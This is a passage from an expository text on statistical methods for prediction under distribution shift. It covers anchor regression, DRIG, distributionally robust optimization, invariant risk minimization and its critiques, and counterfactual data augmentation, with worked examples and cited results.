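The rule with $b = 1.2$ has the lowest error of the three for any $s^2$ between about 1.9 and 9. Its error is somewhat higher than that of least squares if nothing changes, and higher than that of the causal rule if prices vary very widely.

When the anchor is a hospital label, $P_AR$ is the mean error at each hospital. The objective is then the variance of the errors within hospitals plus $\gamma$ times the average square of these means. One can fit the model by multiplying each hospital's average inputs and outcome by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaving each patient's deviations from those averages unchanged, and running least squares on the result. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

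### The theorem

The objective equals a worst-case risk in any linear system of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA.$$

Here $B$ contains the causal coefficients, $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of $A$, and $M$ describes how much each anchor shifts each variable. An intervention replaces $MA$ with some new shift $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every $b$,

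$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - P_AR)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR)^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big],$$

$$C^\gamma = \big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top\big\}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the squared size of $v$ in any direction is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared size of the training shifts in that direction. So $\gamma = 4$ covers shifts up to twice their typical size in training. The same holds for random shifts if one replaces $vv^\top$ with its average. Because the theorem is an equality, the bound is tight. In the example, the worst error of the rule $b = 1.2$ over all $s^2 \leq 4$ is exactly 0.80, and no other linear rule has a lower worst-case error.

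Least squares is the case $\gamma = 1$, so it has a guarantee for shifts no larger than those in the training data. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression. The cigarette price is an instrument because it affects tumours only through smoking, so the limit is the causal coefficient. When $\gamma = 0$, the method removes the anchor's influence from the data before fitting, which gives $b = 2$, the best rule if prices stop varying.

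When an anchor is not an instrument, the limit as $\gamma$ grows need not be the causal rule. Suppose that districts with cheap cigarettes also have dirtier air, which adds $A/2$ to tumour extent. The error of the rule $bX$ becomes $(1.5-b)A + (2-b)H$. As $\gamma$ grows, $b$ approaches 1.5, which has an error of 0.25 for every $s^2$. The causal rule $b = 1$ has a larger error of $1 + s^2/4$, which grows without bound as $s^2$ increases. This guarantee covers interventions that act directly on the outcome, which the guarantees for causal parents exclude, but only because future changes act on smoking and tumours in the same proportion as past ones. If something shifted smoking alone, the error of the rule with $b = 1.5$ would also be unbounded. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on the hidden confounder, and least squares has lower error than the causal effect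 at every strength of shift.

If $\gamma = 0$ and the limit of large $\gamma$ give the same coefficients, so does every value in between. Under some further conditions, this agreement also implies that there is no hidden confounding and that the coefficients are causal effects. In the original example, the coefficients at the two ends are 2 and 1, and they differ because of the dust.

### Choosing the penalty

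In theory, $\gamma$ is the squared ratio of the size of the largest future shift to the typical size of past shifts. An analyst who knows this ratio can use it to set $\gamma$ directly, but few analysts know it.

The expected squared error depends on the value of the anchor. If the inputs, outcome and anchors are jointly normal, the anchor regression objective equals a quantile of this error over anchor values, and $\gamma$ determines which quantile. With $\gamma = 3.84$, anchor regression minimizes the 95% quantile. Because real data are rarely normal, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation instead. The analyst picks a quantile, holds out whole levels of the anchor (entire days or hospitals), fits the model with several values of $\gamma$, and keeps the value with the lowest error at that quantile across the held-out levels.

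They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with weather as the input and the day as the anchor. A $\gamma$ of about 2 minimized the 90% quantile of daily error, making it about 10% lower than with least squares. For the 5% quantile, which describes the easiest days, the best value was about 0.35. Cross-validation of this kind assumes that future changes will resemble the differences among past days, which is a strong assumption when the concern is a new kind of change.

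The amount of data per environment also limits the protection. Londschien (2026) points out in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that the average error at a hospital is an estimate, and its sampling noise inflates the penalty term. With 20 patients at each hospital, the effective penalty cannot exceed about 20, however large a $\gamma$ the analyst chooses.

### An application to climate

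Climate attribution means working out how much of an observed change has a specific cause. In *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) trained linear models to predict the CO₂ forcing, the extra energy that carbon dioxide adds to the climate, from maps of surface temperature. A stronger sun also warms the surface, so a model can mistake its effect for that of CO₂. The researchers therefore used solar forcing as the anchor. The solar constant, which measures the sun's strength, varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in either direction in the training data and by 25 in the test data.

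Under normal solar conditions, the root mean squared error was 0.33 W/m² for the unprotected model ($\gamma = 1$) and 0.42 W/m² for the protected model ($\gamma = 100$). Under strong solar changes, it rose to 1.32 W/m² for the unprotected model but only to 0.62 W/m² for the protected one. The correlation between the prediction errors and the solar forcing was −0.95 for the unprotected model and −0.42 for the protected one, so some of the sun's influence remained.

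By the theorem's scaling, $\gamma = 100$ covers shifts ten times as large as those in training, but the test shifts were about four times as large. A smaller penalty might have reduced accuracy less when solar output was normal. The data came from idealized simulations with one climate model, where the experimenters could set the solar changes, which is not possible with real observations.

### Anchors that the data record with error

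Often the data contain only a noisy measurement of the anchor. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee then covers a smaller range of interventions. Suppose the analyst has a survey answer $W = A + \text{noise}$ instead of the price $A$, and the noise has variance 1. Only half of the variance of $W$ comes from $A$, which halves the extra protection. Setting $\gamma = 4$ then covers changes up to $s^2 = 1 + 3 \times \tfrac12 = 2.5$ instead of 4. The resulting rule is $b = 1.29$, and its error at $s^2 = 4$ is 0.84 instead of 0.80.

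The loss is small here, and a larger $\gamma$ could offset it if the survey's noise level were known, but that level generally cannot be estimated from data on $X$, $Y$ and $W$ alone. With several anchors, the noise can also distort the shape of the set of covered shifts, in which case no single value of $\gamma$ restores the original shape.

A second noisy measurement $Z$ solves the problem if its noise is independent of the noise in $W$. Whatever $W$ and $Z$ have in common must come from $A$. For a single anchor, Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty term with

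$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]\,\mathbb{E}[RZ]}{\mathbb{E}[WZ]},$$

which in the example equals $(1-b)^2$, the same as if the price were in the data. With several anchors, every direction in which they vary has to affect both measurements.

### Changes in variance, rare changes and unseen directions

Anchor regression learns only from differences in averages. Suppose two equally large hospitals have the same average cigarette price, but the variance of $A$ is 1 at one and 4 at the other, and the data contain only the hospital label. The average error is then zero at both hospitals for every $b$, so the penalty is zero and $\gamma$ has no effect. The method returns $b = 1.29$, the least-squares rule for the pooled data.

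Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, developed a method called DRIG that also uses differences in variance. It takes the environment with the weakest interventions as a reference (environment 0) and minimizes

$$\mathrm{MSE}_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\big(\mathrm{MSE}_e(b) - \mathrm{MSE}_0(b)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_e$ is the mean squared error in environment $e$ and the weights $w_e$ add up to 1. For the two hospitals this equals $(2-b)^2 + (1 + 1.5\gamma)(1-b)^2$. With $\gamma = 5$, the rule is $b = 1.11$ and the guarantee extends to $s^2 = 8.5$. When environments differ only in their averages, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. The gain can be large when there are many inputs, because with two environments anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two dimensions, whereas DRIG can protect in all of them if every variable received an intervention.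 DRIG does require that the reference environment have the smallest noise, though Shen and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough.

Rare shifts are a problem for any method that averages over environments. In an example from Londschien, one input shifts by 1 in 90% of the data, and another shifts by 3 in the remaining 10%. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the rare shift. This setting also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, which never shifts by more than 1. Londschien's method replaces the average squared mean error with its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments, known in finance as conditional value at risk. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it covers the rare shift at $\gamma = 1$.

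He tested the method on New York taxi fares, training on about 6 million trips from July 2019 and testing on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of pickup zones while keeping the average error similar. But the estimates are more variable because they depend heavily on few environments. Ordinary anchor regression is the better choice if the shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as a normal distribution.

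These guarantees do not cover shifts in directions that never varied in training. Suppose cigarettes cost the same everywhere, so that $A$ is always 0. Then $X = H$ and $Y = 2X$ exactly, and anchor regression returns $b = 2$ for every $\gamma$. The data fit a causal coefficient of 1 with harmful dust and a coefficient of 2 with harmless dust equally well. More generally, they fit any coefficient $\beta$ with $Y = \beta X + (2-\beta)H$. If prices later vary so that $A$ has variance 4, the error is $4(\beta-b)^2 + (2-b)^2$. If we know only that $\beta$ lies between 0 and 2, the error for $b = 2$ can be as high as 16, while the error for $b = 1$ is at most 5.

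Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, minimize the worst-case risk over all permitted shifts and all causal models that fit the training data. They prove that existing robustness methods are suboptimal in this partially identified setting. On gene-expression data, those methods did increasingly worse than theirs as more of the test data came from environments unlike those in training.

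The theorems above are for linear models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) applied the same penalty to boosted decision trees, using records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. The penalty improved predictions in new databases, most in those least like the training data. Apart from a preliminary result for unlimited $\gamma$, no robustness guarantee exists for this version. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2023) used rescaled data as extra training examples for neural networks, with clusters of similar cases as the anchor. It reports results competitive with other ways of generating examples, though the gain was marginal on some datasets.

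### Robustness within a statistical distance

A different approach, distributionally robust optimization, usually does not use causal information. It protects against every distribution within some statistical distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. The distance is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one could tell two distributions apart from data.

In the example, raising the variance of $A$ from 1 to 4 moves the data by a divergence of $\tfrac12(4 - 1 - \ln 4) \approx 0.81$. Raising the variance of $H$ from 1 to 4 moves them by the same amount, so a ball of that radius contains both changes. But they call for different rules. When $H$ varies more, the causal rule has an error of 4, anchor regression with $\gamma = 4$ has 2.60, and least squares has 1.25. For normal data like these, the worst distribution in the ball multiplies the training error of every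 rule $bX$ by 4. The rule with the lowest worst case is therefore least squares, with a bound of 2.00. A larger ball raises the bound but doesn't change the rule. (With other data or another loss, it can.)

Shen and colleagues point out that a ball does not account for the direction of shifts, so one large enough to include a distant environment also includes many implausible ones, and the predictions become too cautious. Anchor regression and DRIG use the training environments to learn which directions matter. This helps only if future changes follow those directions. Someone who has a single environment and no anchor, or who fears a change in the dust itself, has more reason to use a ball.

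Group distributionally robust optimization does use environments, and minimizes the largest error among them. It has no parameter like $\gamma$ and cannot protect against shifts larger than those in training. It can also give too much weight to noise. If one hospital measures tumours with a cruder scanner, its errors are large under any rule, and the method may fit that hospital alone. Londschien avoids this by applying the worst-case weights only to the mean errors.

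### What a bound on squared error leaves open

All these guarantees concern mean squared error. In the example, the bound for $\gamma = 4$ is 0.80. A model has that mean squared error if its prediction of tumour extent is off by 0.89 for every patient, or if it is exactly right for 99.2% of patients and off by 10 for the rest. These two cases need very different prediction intervals, and an interval fitted to the errors at $s^2 = 1$ can have different coverage at $s^2 = 4$ even if the bound holds at both.

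The bound also assumes that the noise has the same distribution after the intervention as it had on average in training. Londschien notes that the bound therefore may not hold at a training hospital, even if it covers that hospital's shift, because outcomes there may be noisier than average. The theorem uses only the means and covariances of the variables, so two systems that share these have the same $b$ and the same bound for every $\gamma$, even if large errors are far more common in one than in the other.

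## Can a neural network learn invariant features from several environments?

The methods described so far need inputs that already have a meaning, such as smoking or the price of cigarettes. An image consists of thousands of pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which of them are causal parents of the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its training photos show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert, so it can achieve a low error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a photo of a cow on a beach.

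Comparing data from several environments can help identify which features have a stable relation to the label. If 80% of the cow photos from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the link between pasture and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards the information about which environment each example came from. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate and tries to train the network to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

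### The two-level problem and the gradient penalty

IRM divides a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R_e$ for the risk in training environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

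The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features. A representation that includes the background fails because the best classifier would weight a green background differently in the two countries. For squared error and log loss, the best classifier is the average outcome given the features, so the constraint holds exactly when $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$ is the same in every environment where the value $h$ occurs. IRM is therefore designed to find an invariant predictor, and an exact solution would also be calibrated in each training environment. Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM allows the spread of outcomes around the average to differ between environments.

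The problem has two levels because checking a single candidate $\Phi$ means solving another optimization problem in each environment. That is too expensive for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues considered measuring the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this penalty jumps at exactly the invariant solution. Their practical version, IRMv1, treats the network's output $\Phi(x)$ as the prediction, fixes $w$ at the number 1, and minimizes

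$$\sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment $e$. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the pooled data. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to invariance.

In the smoking example, suppose two equally large hospitals differ only in how sloppy their technicians are, with $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)$ equal to 1 at the first and 4 at the second. For squared error, the gradient in the penalty is $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(f-Y)]$. For the rule $(X_1+X_2)/2$, it is 0 at the first hospital, where the rule is optimal, and 1.5 at the second, where shrinking the predictions would reduce the error. For the rule that uses smoking alone, it is 0 at both. The only other linear rule with a zero gradient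 at both hospitals predicts the average tumour for everyone, and its error is larger. As $\lambda$ grows, IRMv1 therefore approaches the rule that uses smoking alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models with $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. A predictor that is invariant across about $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments is invariant in every environment the theory covers. With 10 inputs and rank 2, that is about 13 environments. They have no such theorem for non-linear networks.

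### Equal risks and worst groups

Two related methods skip the classifier and work with the risks themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which adds the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments to their sum:

$$\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

V-REx targets constant risk across environments, while group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes only the worst risk, $\max_e R_e(f)$, and doesn't aim for any of the three kinds of invariance. Minimizing the worst risk protects against every mixture of the training environments, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of theirs and so can't exceed the largest.

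For the two hospitals, the table gives the best linear rule under each method and its mean squared error, including the error at a new hospital where $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)$ is 25.

| Method | Rule | Error at Var($U_2$) = 1 | Error at Var($U_2$) = 4 | Error at Var($U_2$) = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | $0.71X_1+0.29X_2$ | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.55 |
| group DRO | $0.80X_1+0.20X_2$ | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
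| V-REx or IRMv1 with a very large penalty | $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Group DRO gives the lowest worst-case error for the hospitals in the data. V-REx gives a higher error at both of them in exchange for a risk that stays the same at the third. Group DRO minimizes the worst weighted average of the training risks, with no negative weights. Krueger and colleagues also describe a version that connects the two methods by allowing some negative weights, which puts the worst case beyond the training environments. As the limit on how negative the weights can be is relaxed, this version forces all the training risks to be equal.

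Requiring equal risk across environments can identify the causes of an outcome. In a linear model without hidden confounders, Krueger and colleagues prove that a predictor must be the causal one if its squared error is equal under three different hard interventions on each input. Their proof assumes that the noise in the outcome has the same variance in every environment.

Without that assumption, V-REx can select the wrong input. Suppose the technicians are equally careful at both hospitals, with $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)=1$, but tumours at the second hospital vary more for reasons unrelated to smoking, so that $\mathrm{Var}(U_Y)$ is 1 at the first and 2 at the second. Predicting from smoking alone then gives an error of 1 at the first hospital and 2 at the second. The rule $f = X_2$, which uses the amount of marking as the prediction, has an error of 1 at both. With a very large $\beta$, V-REx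 returns this rule, whose error rises to 25 if $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)$ later rises to 25. IRMv1 still returns the rule that uses smoking alone, because the average tumour at each level of smoking is the same at both hospitals. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, V-REx also did badly when the outcome's noise differed between environments, and IRM did well.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, an artificial task built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0–4 as class 0 and digits 5–9 as class 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so a classifier that recognised every digit would still predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green according to its label, but used the wrong colour in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test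 environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but usually indicates the wrong class in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

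The figures for V-REx and group DRO come from Krueger and colleagues. Both penalties brought the network close to one given no colour information, while the network trained with group DRO relied on colour almost as much as one trained in the ordinary way. The group DRO result agrees with the theory, because colour predicts the label well in every mixture of the two training environments.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRMv1 with many random settings and kept the network with the best minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. This is a problem because in practice nobody has labelled data from the environment they are worried about. Krueger and colleagues reused the settings chosen this way. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with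 squared error and random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss overall than ordinary training. But the network with the best training objective did notably worse on the test data than a constant prediction of zero (halfway between the two classes).

The two penalties also differ when the mix of images changes between environments. V-REx did better than IRM in every tested variant of Colored MNIST where the classes, digits or shades of colour became unbalanced. Krueger and colleagues also tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. At some strong imbalances, IRM never beat guessing and V-REx beat it in only 2% to 24% of trials, so neither method was dependable.

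### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines IRM in a model where some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and $d_e$ others do not. For linear models, it proves that the exact IRM solution ignores the changing features only if there are more than $d_e$ environments.

For example, suppose marks on the film indicate disease at one hospital but are noise at a second, and the reverse holds for the type of film. Each cue is normal with variance 1, and its mean is $+1$ for sick patients and $-1$ for healthy ones where it is informative, and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the two cues then has a mean of $\pm 1$ and a variance of 2 at both hospitals. Because the sum has the same relation to disease at both, it passes IRM's test, and adding it to the truly invariant features lowers the error. But the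 sum is useless at a third hospital where neither cue is informative. IRM would have excluded the sum if the training data had included that hospital.

Real images have many more than two background features, and most datasets come from only a few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only the changing features can satisfy the constraint and have lower error than the best invariant predictor if those features are informative enough in training.

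In the non-linear case, even more environments than changing features need not suffice. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that behaves differently in two regions. Within a certain distance of the typical feature values of each training environment, it uses only the invariant features. Everywhere else it uses all features, just as ordinary training would. The share of training data outside the first region is at most

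$$\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the region. With 100 changing features and $\epsilon = 2$, that is about 4 cases in a million. The IRM penalty for this network is tiny, and telling it apart from the invariant one would take an enormous sample. In a new environment far from all the old ones, nearly every case falls outside the region. If the changing features' relation to the label reverses there, the network can be wrong in about 97% of cases.

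The same argument applies to V-REx. The argument proves that such a network exists and looks nearly optimal, but not that training would find it. Still, a low penalty in training does not guarantee good performance in a distant environment, which is the situation IRM was meant for.

### Why the gradient penalty can favour colour

Rosenfeld's examples need many features or distant environments, but Kamath and colleagues found a failure with two bits of input, two training environments and unlimited data. The outcome $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit $X_1$ (the digit) equals $Y$ in 90% of cases in every environment. The second bit $X_2$ (the colour) equals $Y$ in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The invariant feature is the stronger one here, unlike in the original Colored MNIST.

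The table gives each method's predictions for $X_1 = 1$ and half its mean squared error in each environment. Flipping both bits reverses the sign of the prediction, so the predictions shown determine the rest.

| Method | Prediction if $X_2=1$ | Prediction if $X_2=-1$ | Loss, 80% | Loss, 75% | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
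| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour *more* than ordinary training does, and increasing $\lambda$ makes this worse. All three rules give the same yes-or-no answer, the one the digit indicates, and differ only in their confidence, so comparing their accuracies would not reveal the problem.

The cause is a gap between the constraint and the penalty. Exact IRM requires the average outcome to match between environments at each value of the features. Where the IRMv1 rule predicts 0.96, the average outcome is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. Where it predicts 0.29, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The rule is clearly not invariant. But the gradient is a single number per environment, which adds up these gaps with weights, and in both environments the overprediction at 0.96 exactly cancels the underprediction at 0.29. (According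 to Wald and colleagues, calibrating the predictor in every environment does lead to the invariant rule here.)

More environments of the same kind do not help, because the cancellation occurs no matter how often colour agrees with the outcome. IRMv1 returns the digit-only rule if the average agreement over the training environments is roughly between 29% and 71%, because that rule then has the lowest loss of the rules with zero penalty. The result was less extreme in an experiment with real networks and coloured digits, where IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training rather than a higher one. For both methods, the network with the best value of its training objective did about as well as a constant prediction of zero.

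Even exact IRM can choose badly if there are several invariant predictors. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment and another has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second, even though its worst-case loss is higher. This can happen because IRM does not require a predictor to have the same loss in every environment.

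### Invariance in finite samples

The results so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, no two environments agree exactly, so a strict constraint excludes every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments from which IRMv1 learns the invariant rule, and changed their probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise. With a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 then predicted zero for every input. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

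Lin and colleagues, whose experiment with 1,024 environments is described above, explain why dividing a fixed dataset into more environments harms V-REx so much. The part of the penalty due to true differences in risk grows in proportion to the number of environments, but the part due to sampling noise grows with the square of that number, because there are more terms and each is computed from fewer cases. With enough environments, noise determines which features have the smaller penalty.

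Their own method instead trains one model to predict the environment (for example, the date) from the features, and a second to predict it from the features and the label. If the label doesn't improve the prediction, the features are invariant. Each class contains plenty of cases even if each date has only one. On Colored MNIST with 1,024 environments, this method reached 67.2%, compared with 50.4% for IRMv1 and 58.3% for the best of the other methods they tried.

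### Accuracy on realistic data

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who are also authors of the IRM paper, released DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with common rules for tuning and choosing models. They found that no method reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on the four cheapest datasets and compared its accuracy (in %) with the DomainBed results for the other two methods:

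| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

PACS, for instance, contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The largest difference in any column is 1.4 points, between V-REx and IRM on PACS, and neither method beats ordinary training by more than 0.7 points on any dataset. Even Colored MNIST shows no gain. Model selection in these experiments is based on accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label well in those environments, so this procedure favours networks that use colour.

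Later versions of IRM did not change this picture much. Some compress the features, some set up a game between the environments, and others use Bayesian estimates to reduce overfitting. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, conclude that no approximation of IRM generally outperforms well-tuned ordinary training on new environments. They also find that on Colored MNIST, test accuracy rises as training accuracy falls, and they take this as a sign that the methods failed to learn invariant features. That inference seems too strong, because some loss of training accuracy is unavoidable on this task. A perfectly invariant network would reach 75% in training, about 10 points less than one that uses only the colour.

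Images are a hard case because the network has to discover the features. With tables of named variables, researchers can pick the causal ones themselves, as Nastl and Hardt did in 2024 for 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all available variables were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one. Using only causal variables also did not reduce the accuracy lost in moving to the new domain.

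Defenders of invariance can reply that these benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. Arjovsky and colleagues made this point about images before DomainBed existed. People label photos by looking at the pixels, and different annotators do this in much the same way in every environment, so the distribution of the label given the whole image is already stable. Krueger and colleagues add that under this kind of shift, called covariate shift, a method that only promotes invariance has no instability to remove and should not be expected to beat ordinary training. IRM can help more when the label comes from a source other than the image, as when a network predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray.

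A similar reply applies to the tabular tasks. The theorems show an advantage for causal predictors only when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily strong and leave the outcome's equation unchanged. Real populations may differ only mildly, in which case using all inputs can be more accurate, as it was with the technicians' marks, or they may differ in the outcome's equation itself. The selected variables may also omit some of the outcome's parents or have hidden confounders, in which case the theorems do not apply to them.

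These replies are consistent with the theorems, but they mean the methods are worth using in fewer situations. If 16 real tasks contain no shift strong enough to favour causal variables, a user needs a specific reason to expect one, such as knowing that a hospital is about to change how it records a measurement.

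## What do counterfactual examples add?

IRM and related methods compare environments to find out which features have a stable relation to the label. People often know this already. Anyone who reads film reviews knows that the word "horror" does not make a review negative, even if most reviews of horror films in some dataset are negative. *Counterfactual data augmentation* puts such knowledge into the training data by adding edited copies of the examples. (Here "counterfactual" refers to a changed input, not to the outcome under a treatment that someone might choose.)

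An editor can change the words that determine the label and flip the label, so that "captivating" becomes "mind-numbing" and a positive review becomes negative. Or the editor can change something irrelevant and keep the label, as when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Suppose a dataset has 100 reviews of horror films, 80 of them negative, and 100 reviews of romances, 30 of them negative. Adding one edited copy of each review has these effects:

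| Training data | Negative among horror | Negative among romance | Negative overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| original reviews | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| with copies that flip the label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| with copies that switch the genre and keep the label | 55% | 55% | 55% |

With either kind of edit, genre no longer predicts the label. Edits that flip the label also set the overall share of negative reviews to 50%, whatever it was before.

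### Paying people to edit reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite a sample of 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative, so that the opposite label applied to each. Workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65.

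The researchers then trained several models on about 1,700 of the originals, their revisions, or both. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of a linear model based on word counts and of BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text.

| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
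| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model trained on the original reviews was no better than guessing on the revised ones. In linear models trained on either set alone, "romantic" predicted a positive review and "horror" a negative one, but these associations disappeared when the researchers trained on both sets together. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than two points, compared with training on the same number of originals.

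The more important test is on text that nobody edited. Kaushik and colleagues tried five types of model on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp posts. Training on the combined data gave better results than training on the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For BERT, the gain was between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

### Features that nobody edits

Results were worse for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and found that adding edited examples improved performance on other datasets no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. The edited examples also sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult cases.

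Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a photo caption describes two children eating pizza. The sentence "The two children are eating" follows from it, and an editor flips the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both copies, once with each label, so in this pair it doesn't help predict the label, just as genre didn't in the film reviews. The model learns to ignore numbers and then misses the contradiction in "The three children are eating".

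For a linear model, Joshi and He prove that such incomplete edits can be worse than none. In one case of their model, genuine and spurious features are equally informative in training, and editors change only features that carry a quarter of the genuine signal. The mean squared gap between the model's predictions and those of the ideal robust model is then 0.30, compared with 0.17 without any edits.

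They found the same pattern in real data. They trained one model on 700 original SNLI examples and 700 edits that only inserted words, and a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. The model trained on edits was more accurate on test cases made by inserting words (79% against 75%), but less accurate on cases where editors had replaced single words (68% against 75%) or changed a negation (55% against 69%). Using more kinds of edit with the same number of examples improved accuracy on a different dataset.

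Edits can also create new shortcuts. Crowd workers often turn a sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", which strengthens the link between negation and contradiction in the training data. On a test where that link is misleading, the model trained on edits was 49.6% accurate, compared with 57.5% for the model trained on ordinary examples.

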